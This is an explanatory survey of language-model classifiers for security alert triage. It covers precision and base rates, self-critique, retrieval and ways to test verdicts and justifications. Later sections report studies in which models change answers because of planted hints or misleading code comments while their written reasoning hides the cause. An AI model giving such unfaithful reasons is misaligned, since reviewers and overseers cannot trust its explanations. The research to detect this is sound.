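# Self-reflection, retrieval and false positives in language-model classifiers

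## What a language-model classifier does and how it can be wrong

A language-model classifier is a large language model that assigns labels to items. The model is a general program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of text. It becomes a classifier when somebody gives it an item, a question with a fixed set of answers, and an instruction to pick one. The question may be whether a function in a program is vulnerable, a software package is malicious, an email is a phishing attempt, or a post on a social network breaks the platform's rules. The label the classifier picks is its *verdict*. Most of these uses need only two labels, "alarm" and "no alarm". Because the model writes text, it can also give reasons for its verdict, which most older classifiers could not do.

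### A warning about a piece of code

Much of the research comes from software security, where the classifier usually checks another tool's output. That tool is often a code scanner, also called a static analysis or SAST (static application security testing) tool, which searches a program's source code for flaws without running it. A typical scanner marks the places where outside input enters and the operations an attacker could misuse, then reports every route data might take from one to the other. Scanners over-warn by design. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) explains that they treat nearly every path through the code as possible to avoid missing a flaw, and that they work with incomplete models of library functions and of the programmer's own safety checks.

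*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of small Java test programs. The program reads a value from a web request, and an attacker could set that value to anything. It stores the value in a lookup table under one key and a fixed, harmless string under another. It then fetches the harmless string and uses it to build an operating-system command, so the attacker's text never reaches the command. Two well-known scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, still warn of command injection (an outsider inserting instructions into a system command) because they follow data into and out of the table without keeping track of the keys.

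*Alert triage* is the slow work of sorting a scanner's warnings into real problems and false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Chinese technology company Tencent, developers inspect every warning, a second reviewer re-examines each one they dismissed, and each round takes about ten minutes. Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for attacks, do much the same with their own alerts. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a wrongly closed alert in these centres may get no further review, so the attack proceeds, while a wrongly escalated one uses up analysts' attention.

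A language-model classifier takes over part of this job. It receives the warning, the code and the question "Is this warning real?" For the lookup-table program, the correct verdict is "no alarm".

### Counting the errors

An item is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a hypothetical run on 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful items and raises an alarm on 5% of the harmless ones.

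| | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | true positive: 90 | false positive: 495 |
| No alarm | false negative: 10 | true negative: 9,405 |

Four ratios describe the run:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that raise an alarm: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
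- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right: 90 of 585, or about 15%.

So eleven in every thirteen alarms are false, even though the classifier's recall and false positive rate both look respectable. At Tencent's ten to twenty minutes per warning, the 495 false alarms would take between 80 and 165 hours to review. Accuracy is misleading here because the classifier is right on about 95% of the items, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%.

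The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) states for any rare event, is

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. When b is tiny, the term with f in it swamps the rest. To get precision up to one half in the example, with recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%; for a precision of 90% it would have to fall to 0.1%. The point is an old one in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to Stefan Axelsson, who argued in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as high recall, and it finds the lesson still poorly absorbed.

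The formula also shows why precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use. About 52% of the OWASP Benchmark's test programs are vulnerable. With the same recall and false positive rate, the imaginary classifier would have a precision of 95% there instead of 15%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare threats but warns that both can mislead when a dataset contains too many harmful items.

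Triage falls somewhere in between, because the scanner has already let most harmless code through without a warning. In Tencent's dataset, 105 of 433 warnings were real, a base rate of 24%. At that rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 85%. That figure is probably too high, because harmless code that has already triggered a warning is likely to be harder to clear than harmless code in general, so the false positive rate would probably be above 5%.

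A classifier's recall and false positive rate together make up its *operating point*. Builders can shift it, for instance by telling the model to raise an alarm only when it can describe a complete attack. This will usually reduce both false and true alarms. A rise in precision is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful from harmless, because it may just be raising fewer alarms.

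### When "positive" means the opposite

All these definitions treat harmful items as the positive class, the class the classifier is looking for. Triage studies often treat false alarms as the positive class instead, because their purpose is to find and discard them. Precision and recall then measure how well the classifier identifies false alarms.

Suppose a triage model receives the 585 alarms from the example and dismisses 400 of them, 390 rightly and 10 wrongly. It keeps 80 real problems and 105 false alarms. A paper could truthfully report either of two pairs of precision and recall for this model, depending on which class it treats as positive. If real problems are the positive class, precision is 80 out of 185, or 43%, and recall is 80 out of 90, or 89%. If false alarms are the positive class, precision is 390 out of 400, or 97.5%, and recall is 390 out of 495, or 79%.

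Some papers use both conventions. Xiong and Zhang count vulnerabilities as positive in their first experiment and false alarms as positive in the next two, and say so. Iranmanesh and colleagues define recall as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities, but then interpret high precision as a sign that the models rarely suppress real vulnerabilities, which follows only if false alarms are the positive class. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" for both a scanner's mistaken warning and a real warning that the model labels as mistaken, and they acknowledge this in a footnote. Under the usual convention, the second would be a false negative.

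Du and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting precision and recall for both classes, but they also use "false positive rate" for the share of warnings that are false. This share equals one minus the scanner's precision, and it can be very high even when the scanner raises no warnings on most harmless code. Before comparing two triage papers, it helps to reconstruct the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives from the figures each paper reports.

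### Four additions to a bare verdict

The simplest classifier reads one prompt and answers with one word. Builders can add reasoning, reflection and retrieval, which *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) groups together as techniques for improving a model's decisions.

A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before its verdict. Sometimes a phrase like "let's think step by step" is enough to prompt it, and many recent models write it without any instruction. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave fuller instructions, telling its models to identify the values that an outsider might control, trace them to the risky operations, name the checks that guard each one, and only then write a verdict. This reasoning can affect the verdict because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before.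 Once the model has written that the command uses the harmless string, the verdict can build on that sentence, and it can build just as easily on a mistaken one.

A *self-critique step* is a further model call that reviews a verdict and may change it. The prompt for this call contains the item, the verdict and usually the reasons for it, and asks the model to check them. The reviewer may be the same model or a different one. *Self-reflection* is the general name for a model examining its own reasoning or output. If the step reviews only positive verdicts, it can remove some but cannot add any, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can rise.

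*Retrieval* means fetching material from outside the model and the original prompt and adding it to what the model reads. This material can include *labelled examples*, which are past items with known verdicts, chosen because they resemble the new one. A search program compares the new warning with a store of old ones and copies the closest few into the prompt, along with their verdicts. The model reads these examples, but its parameters don't change. For the lookup-table program, a helpful example would be an earlier injection warning that a developer dismissed because the dangerous value never left the table. It would show how people judged similar code, but not what the new code does.

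Retrieval can also fetch *case evidence*, which is facts about the item being classified. The lookup-table program is contained in one file. If the table were in a helper class elsewhere in the project, a model that read only the flagged file would have to guess which value the lookup returns, unless the helper was fetched too. For a suspicious email, the missing fact might be the age of the sender's web domain. For a software package, it might be the script that runs on installation. A pipeline may gather such facts beforehand, or the model may request files one after another until it reaches a verdict, in which case the system is usually called an agent.

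### Wrong verdicts and bad reasons

A *wrong verdict* is an alarm on a harmless item or a missing alarm on a harmful one. For example, an alarm on the harmless lookup-table program would be wrong, and anyone who knows the program's true label can spot the error.

A classifier can give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. An *unsupported justification* is a stated reason that neither the input nor the retrieved material supports. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short C program that has a use-after-free flaw, meaning that it uses memory after releasing it. The program first calls a helper function that only removes an entry from an index, though an outdated comment beside the call suggests that the helper disposes of the entry. The flaw occurs several lines later, when the program releases the entry and then reads its name for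 a log message. The model's verdict, "vulnerable", was correct, but its explanation relied on the comment and put the flaw at the wrong line. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar report, which attributes the problem to one string operation and describes the operation that actually causes it as good practice. A developer who acted on that report would probably repair the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

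A statement can be unsupported without being false. In another case from Hu and colleagues, a model gave a "not vulnerable" verdict on the ground that the operating system's kernel, by convention, always calls the function with a valid argument. That may be true, but nothing in the code the model received showed it, and a reviewer with the same code could not have confirmed it. Writers often call such statements *hallucinations*, a looser term that also covers factual errors.

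An *unfaithful justification* is a stated reason that did not produce the verdict, whether or not the reason is true. The idea comes from research on explaining models, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes how convincing people find an explanation (its plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process (its faithfulness). Researchers usually demonstrate unfaithfulness by planting a misleading hint in the prompt. In the pattern that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes, the model's answer switches to match the hint, but its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

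Suppose that in triage the lookup-table program carries the comment "security team has approved this", and the comment tips the model's verdict to "no alarm". The model's written reason correctly describes the two keys but doesn't mention the comment. The verdict is right and the code fully supports the reason, but the reason is unfaithful because it omits what tipped the verdict. If somebody put the same comment on a program with a real flaw, the model could miss the flaw.

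The two faults require different checks. A reviewer can find an unsupported justification by comparing the reason with the material the model had, which may be tedious but requires only a single output. Finding an unfaithful justification requires changing the input (deleting the comment, for example) and seeing whether the verdict changes, because even a careful reading of the explanation won't reveal the fault.

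### What a second look might do

Many builders expect a second pass to remove careless alarms. The first pass searches a whole item for anything suspicious, and a request value and a system command in the same function may set off an alarm. The second pass only has to test a specific claim against the code. In the lookup-table program, that test leads directly to the two keys. Companies already sell products thatrely on a second pass. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a service that scans code for flaws, describes a stage in which the model re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it and filters out false positives.

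A second look may instead supply better-sounding reasons for the same alarms. The reviewer is often the same model reading the same code, with only its original verdict added, so whatever gap caused the mistake is probably still there. A model asked to find problems also tends to report some, because nearly any code has something to remark on, such as an unchecked return value or a caller that might pass bad data. In a small preliminary trial by Liu and Gao, a model asked to revisit its verdicts wrongly flagged several repaired functions it had previously cleared. Retrieval raises the same doubt, because a file from elsewhere in the project can settle the question or give the model something to cite in support of a mistaken alarm.

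If the second look removes careless alarms, the false positive rate should fall while recall stays roughly the same. If it mostly improves the wording of the justifications, the verdicts should barely change, or the classifier should raise more alarms, while the justifications become more persuasive without being better supported. Both could happen in the same system on different items. A builder who counted only verdicts might then see precision rise and miss that the remaining false alarms had become harder for a human reviewer to recognise.

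## Setting up a test of both verdicts and justifications

Testing whether a second look helps requires two scores from the same run, one for the verdicts and one for the justifications. Collecting the test items takes most of the effort, and both scores depend on them.

### Collecting the items

Almost any classifier will look good if the harmless test items don't resemble the harmful ones. A useful test set therefore includes *hard negatives*, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones. For code, the hard negative is usually a flawed function after its developers have fixed it, and the original version is the harmful item. For phishing, a hard negative might be a genuine password-reset email. The lookup-table program is also a hard negative, because changing one key would make it fetch the attacker's text instead of the fixed string.

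Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, measured how much this choice matters. They fine-tuned five small open models on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated harmless ones, and had them answer without reasoning. On new functions of the same kind, the models flagged 22% to 30% of the harmless code. When the harmless code was repaired versions of vulnerable functions, they flagged 94% to 95% of it. Their recall on that dataset was about 97%, so they flagged nearly everything. Their F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and often a paper's headline number) was still 72% to 73%. Flagging every function in that dataset would have scored about 72%.

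Pairs of flawed and repaired code also allow stricter scoring, where a classifier gets credit only if it flags the flawed version and clears the repaired one. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and a classifier that flags everything would score zero. Hu and colleagues gave four models 64 such pairs, all involving use-after-free flaws, and the models flagged both versions in 33% to 58% of the pairs.

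The labels need checking as well. Huang, Sun and colleagues merged three public datasets on evidence that more than half of the labels in each are accurate, which is a low bar. If a tenth of the "harmless" items contained flaws, a perfect classifier would appear to have a false positive rate of 10%. Repaired code can also be wrongly labeled harmless, because a repair removes one flaw and may leave others. It helps to ask the model about a named type of flaw and to have a person review every alarm on a repaired item.

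Since the test will also score reasons, each harmful item needs a recorded root cause. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 draft root causes for about 5,000 known flaws, using the official description, the fix and the developers' discussion of each. Two of the researchers then worked out the causes of 100 randomly chosen flaws without seeing the drafts, and agreed with the draft every time. Even so, they evaluated models only on the 114 flaws whose causes people had verified, and on the repaired versions.

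To estimate how many false alarms a classifier will raise in use, the builder needs a separate random sample of harmless items from wherever the classifier will run. For triage, this means a random sample of the scanner's false warnings. Hard negatives are unsuitable for this estimate because ordinary traffic contains few of them.

### Checking for memorised items

Publicly known flaws come with public fixes, catalogue entries and blog posts, which may all be in a model's training data. The model can then recognise an item without analysing it. The cleanest way to prevent this is to use items that became public after the training data ends. There are never many of these, so the test also needs older items, which require other checks.

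One way to check whether a model remembers a test item is to show it the first half of the function and ask for the rest, or to give it only the function's name and ask what was wrong with it. If it answers accurately, the item should be removed from the test set. The model's stated reasons can also show that it is relying on memory. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a catalogued flaw or a known fix, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. It flagged both the flawed and the repaired version of one Linux kernel function while citing a catalogue entry. Remembering that a function once had a flaw doesn't help a model tell the two versions apart.

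Another check is to change how an item looks without changing what it does. Huang, Sun and colleagues renamed functions and parameters, inserted code that can never run, and added comments and blank space. The F1 scores of models that answered without reasoning fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points, while those of models trained to reason first mostly changed by about a point or less. The test can't show whether a drop like this comes from memory or from a reliance on names and layout. A stable score doesn't rule out memory either, since a model may have memorised a famous function well enough to recognise it under new names.

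Retrieval can also leak answers. If the store of labelled examples holds the repaired version of a function in the test set, the search program will find it and give the model something close to the answer. Huang, Sun and colleagues prevented the equivalent problem in training by keeping everything from one code change on the same side of the split. For a retrieval store, splitting by project or by date is even safer.

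### Running the set-ups on equal budgets

Reasoning, self-critique and retrieval can each be on or off, which makes eight set-ups, from a bare verdict to all three together. If the system can retrieve both labelled examples and case evidence, there are sixteen. Running them all takes more work than comparing the builder's preferred set-up with a bare verdict, but it is the only way to tell which addition improved the results, or whether one undid another's gains.

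The additions also use different amounts of computing, and a model often does better with more computing, however it is used. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a "debate" in which three copies of a model from early 2023 criticised one another's answers to school mathematics problems. The debate used nine responses per problem and was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the majority answer from nine attempts by the same model was right 88.2% of the time, so the debate's gain over a single answer isn't evidence that the criticism helped.

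Every elaborate set-up should be compared with a simple baseline given the same budget, usually a majority vote over repeated direct answers. Counting responses is a rough way to match budgets because their lengths vary so much. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models and found that their median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Total compute per item, including the compute used to read retrieved text, is a fairer measure. Retrieval also needs its own control, in which the model reads the same amount of text from unrelated files, to show whether the retrieved content helps or a longer prompt simply makes the model more cautious.

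The baseline classifier, which answers without self-reflection, should also have a good prompt. In a constrained writing task from earlier work, self-correction had raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang, Chen and colleagues moved the detailed instructions from the critique prompt into the first prompt, and the first answer alone scored 81.8. Adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also found that some earlier experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but no deployed classifier would have those answers.

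Prompts and settings should be final before anyone looks at the test items. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) ran most of their 13 models under 15 combinations of prompting strategy and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With one strategy, Qwen3 Coder's F1 score was 0 at the lowest temperature and 1 at the highest. If researchers choose the best of 15 combinations by its score on the test items, the score they report is partly due to luck. Choosing the combination on a separate tuning set avoids this.

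### From counts to precision

For each set-up, the builder should report recall and the false positive rate, along with the counts used to calculate them. The builder should then calculate precision from these rates, using the formula in the previous section and the base rate where the classifier will be used.

Small counts are less informative than their percentages suggest. A study of 50 alerts, which the section on evidence about the case itself covers, includes a result of 21 right out of 22, or 95%. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version puts this result between 87% and 104%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, behaves better near 0% and 100%:

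(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 21 out of 22, the interval runs from about 78% to 99%, so the classifier could miss anywhere from about one item in a hundred to more than one in five. A perfect score can also have a wide interval. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports 100% from 13 cases, with a lower bound of 77%.

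Accounting for the base rate increases the uncertainty. Ryan and colleagues estimated that the Python package index holds about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. To save compute, they tested verdicts on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, and four models classified every file correctly under their best settings. With no false alarms among 93 benign items, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate extends to 4.0%. At that rate, with 73 benign packages per malicious one and recall still perfect, precision would be about 26%. The observed precision was 100%, and the sample is too small to distinguish between the two. The benign packages were also the shortest available with at least 20 lines, which keeps length from revealing the answer but makes them less typical of the index.

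The remedy is to include more harmless items in the test, and these are usually easy to find. In the previous section's example, the classifier needed a false positive rate of 0.1% to reach a precision of 90%. Even if a classifier raises no false alarms, the test needs about 3,800 harmless items to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.1%.

### Comparing two set-ups on the same items

When two set-ups have judged the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Suppose a direct prompt raises false alarms on 45 of 300 harmless items, and a version with retrieval on 33. The intervals are 11% to 19% and 8% to 15%. They overlap, which might suggest that the improvement is noise. Whether it is depends on how the errors line up, and the same totals can hide quite different patterns:

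| Harmless items with a false alarm from | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| both set-ups | 29 | 5 |
| the direct prompt only | 16 | 40 |
| retrieval only | 4 | 28 |
| neither | 251 | 227 |

McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the items on which the set-ups disagree. If retrieval made no difference to the false positive rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either set-up. In pattern A, the 20 disagreements split 16 to 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 1% of the time, so retrieval probably did reduce false alarms. In pattern B, the split is 40 to 28, and chance would produce one at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. Retrieval mostly replaced one set of false alarms with another in that pattern.

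The test should run separately on harmful and harmless items, because a set-up can improve on one and get worse on the other. Eight set-ups allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and one or two would probably look convincing by chance, so it's better to choose the few comparisons that matter before running the test.

The coin-flip reasoning also assumes that the items are independent. Ten functions from one project, all repaired in the same way, are closer to one item than to ten. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, had about four pieces of reasoning per question, and their intervals hardly changed when they recalculated them by resampling whole questions. For code, resampling whole projects would account for the dependence between functions.

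### Scoring justifications claim by claim

To score a justification, a reader splits it into separate factual claims and looks for the passage that supports each one, in the item itself or in the retrieved material. Suppose a model clears the lookup-table program and gives a reason containing four claims:

| Claim | Supporting passage | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a web request | the line that reads the request | supported |
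| The program stores it under its own key | the line that writes to the table | supported |
| The command uses the fixed string | the lookup, and the line that builds the command | supported |
| The web framework strips dangerous characters | none | unsupported |

One claim in four is unsupported. A further mark, "contradicted", is useful for claims that the code shows to be false. It also helps to note which claims the verdict depends on. In this example, the verdict would still hold without the fourth claim but not without the third. It makes sense to report the share of claims that are unsupported, the share of justifications with at least one unsupported claim, and the share in which the verdict depends on an unsupported claim. The number of claims per justification should be reported too, since a model can improve its score by making very few claims.

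A justification can describe the code accurately and never mention the flaw, so support alone doesn't show that the model found the right problem. The test items therefore need recorded root causes. Lu and colleagues compared the cause each model gave with the recorded one and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. *DREA* (2026) calls the equivalent figure the "Lucky Hit Rate" and calculates it only for vulnerable code that the model flagged. Its test is strict, because a plausible flaw other than the documented one counts as a miss. Lu and colleagues also reclassify some alarms on repaired code as correct, for example when the stated reason recognises the fix. That may fairly reflect what the model understood, but the alarm would still reach a developer, so a builder should count it as a false positive.

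Published rates vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. Hu and colleagues had two security experts audit explanations from four models, and reported that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their breakdown of all the responses fits that figure only for Sonnet 5. For the other three models, 19% to 28% of responses contained unverifiable claims about code the model hadn't seen, and hardly any cited outside knowledge. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) graded each explanation as a whole for correctness and comprehensiveness, and gave full marks to 93.6% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Ryan and colleagues asked models which of 47 suspicious behaviours a malicious package contained. The models named at least one correctly in 92.2% of responses, but gave exactly the right list in 0.3%.

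Checking claims by hand is slow, so most studies use another language model as the judge, which itself needs to be tested. Lu and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with people's on 400 explanations, half with a stated cause that the judge had labeled as matching the record and half with one it had labeled as not matching. The judge was wrong on 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, so it would tend to overestimate the amount of bad reasoning.

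Hu and colleagues make the judge's work easier by having the classifier fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. For memory flaws, the record lists each pointer, each operation on it and the pointer's resulting state. A simple program can then check some claims, such as whether a named variable exists in the code. Omissions are also easier to spot in the record than in fluent text. Because the format is fixed, the researchers can plant errors automatically and count how many the judge catches. They report that their checker found 87% of the reasoning errors that an ordinary model judge, reading free prose, had missed.

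### Changing the cited evidence

Claim-by-claim scoring shows whether the cited evidence exists. To find out whether that evidence influenced the verdict, the builder has to change it. In the lookup-table program, the decisive claim cites the line that fetches the fixed string. Changing the key on that line makes the program fetch the attacker's text, so the correct verdict becomes "alarm". The model then judges the edited program without seeing its earlier reasoning. If it still clears the program, its original verdict probably didn't depend on the cited line.

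Deleting the evidence is quicker but harder to interpret, because the model may react to the gap in the text rather than to the loss of the evidence. One control is to delete an uncited passage of similar length instead. Another is to run the unedited item several times to see how often the verdict changes by itself. A verdict can also legitimately stay the same if another passage establishes the same fact, in which case the test has to delete both passages.

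Testers should also edit things the justification never mentions, such as comments, file names or the author's name. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* found that some edits substantially changed models' decisions but never appeared in their explanations. Models mentioned changed numbers more readily than changed wording, though numbers are also easier to mention.

A related test edits the explanation instead of the item. In the version that *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes, the model minimally edits its explanation to support the opposite label, then classifies the same item again given the edited explanation. If the verdict flips, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a flip shows only that the model follows an explanation it is given, and the model may have reached its first verdict in some other way.

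Tests that delete the reasoning have a similar weakness. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without their chain of thought, and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached it before reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that this measure largely tracks the model's accuracy, because a model that can easily answer a question will get it right with or without the reasoning.

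Angdembay and colleagues found the same problem in a finer version of the test, which removes one step at a time. They compared it with human labels on 633 pieces of reasoning using AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random unfaithful example as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Step removal scored 0.349, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it tended to rank faithful reasoning as more suspicious. Their explanation is that a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a rationalisation written around an answer fails without it. Editing the evidence in the item largely avoids this problem, because it changes the correct answer.

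### Experiments on unfaithful reasoning

The best-known experiments add a hint to the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks with biased prompts. In some, the options in the worked examples were reordered so that the right answer was always "A". In others, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy on the suite of tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning supported the biased answers without mentioning the hint.

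Those models weren't trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the idea with two models that were. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, so length isn't evidence that reasoning is faithful.

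Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the answer switched to that option, a judge read the reasoning and decided whether it acknowledged the hint. The answer switched in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation. Models most often acknowledged hints that suggested cheating, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%). They were least likely to acknowledge the hint when told that they had given the hinted answer before (35.5%), which is worrying because a self-critique step gives its reviewer similar information.

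These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a looser definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Each question was run only once without a hint, so some of the switches may also have happened by chance.

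Young's keyword search also found that the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while their final answers mentioned it in about 28.6%. This difference matters for any product that hides the chain of thought, so a builder should score the text that reviewers will read.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it was given, and that searching the reasoning for mentions of the hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. In the earlier triage example, the approval comment might lead a model to look harder for a safeguard. If the model finds one and bases its verdict on it, the stated reason is incomplete but hardly fabricated. A builder can check what influenced the verdict by removing the comment and the safeguard in turn.

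Planted hints are also becoming less informative, since newer models follow them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, replace them with a prediction test. A model gives a yes-or-no verdict on a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a real case that differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

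(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide. But any competent explainer could have supplied much of that information, since the score fell by only 2 to 4 points when the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same verdict. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the sexes of the two groups of pedestrians were swapped.

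This test suits a classifier well because hard negatives already come in near-identical pairs. A reviewer reads the verdict and reason for one item in a pair and predicts the verdict for the other. The other tests are still needed. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), no single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests.

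### Why good support doesn't settle the matter

The approval comment example showed that a justification can fully pass the claim-by-claim check and still be unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes two routes from a prompt to an answer: the prompt can shape reasoning that determines the answer, or it can produce the answer directly, along with reasoning that doesn't affect it. A capable model can write accurate, sufficient reasons on either route, especially when the verdict is right and true reasons are easy to find.

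In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered a mathematics problem with option E, which was wrong. When given a hint towards the correct option, B, it produced a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second response would have no reason to be suspicious. In their comparison with human labels, counting the unsupported steps in the reasoning detected unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.569, barely better than chance.

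A model judge that read the question and the reasoning did better, at 0.771. But it scored 0.832 on right answers and only 0.635 on wrong ones, where none of the automatic measures beat chance. The questions covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, so the figures may not carry over to security. If the pattern does, these methods would be less reliable on false positives, because every false positive is a wrong answer. For those items, editing the evidence and rerunning the classifier is likely to reveal more than reading its reasons again.

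## Deciding whether the model should reason before it answers

Many recent models reason by default, so a builder may end up with a reasoning classifier without having chosen one. The choice is worth testing separately, because reasoning adds time and tokens to every item and can change how readily a classifier flags items as well as how often it is right.

### From a direct answer to a reasoned one

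A classifier that answers directly goes straight from the input to a label. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, treat reasoning as a stage in between. With x for the input, z for the reasoning and y for the label, the two procedures are:

- direct: x → y, where y is the label with the highest probability p(y | x)
- reasoned: x → z → y, where the model draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z)

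Because the model draws z afresh each time, another run may produce different reasoning, and with it a different verdict.

The probability that the model gives to "alarm" also works as a score. The system normally raises an alarm when the score passes one half, but a builder can set the threshold at 0.9 or 0.99 instead, and each threshold gives a different operating point. Reasoning can improve the classifier by ranking harmful items above harmless ones more reliably. It can also change how many items pass the threshold, but a builder could do that without reasoning by moving the threshold. When recall and the false positive rate fall by similar amounts, reasoning is more likely to have had the second effect.

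### Telling caution from accuracy

The fine-tuning study by Huang, Sun and colleagues shows why this matters. They trained each of their five small models twice, once to give only a label and once to write its reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning for the training examples, with the correct label and the developers' description of the change already in its prompt. These are the results when both training and testing used vulnerable functions and their repaired versions:

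| Model | Recall, direct → reasoned | False positive rate, direct → reasoned | Gap in points, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% → 49.3% | 62.5% → 43.0% | 9.9 → 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.4% → 53.9% | 61.1% → 47.3% | 11.4 → 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7% → 59.8% | 67.6% → 54.0% | 10.0 → 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 73.5% → 46.3% | 68.3% → 40.5% | 5.2 → 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 56.7% → 52.8% | 45.8% → 49.7% | 11.0 → 3.1 |

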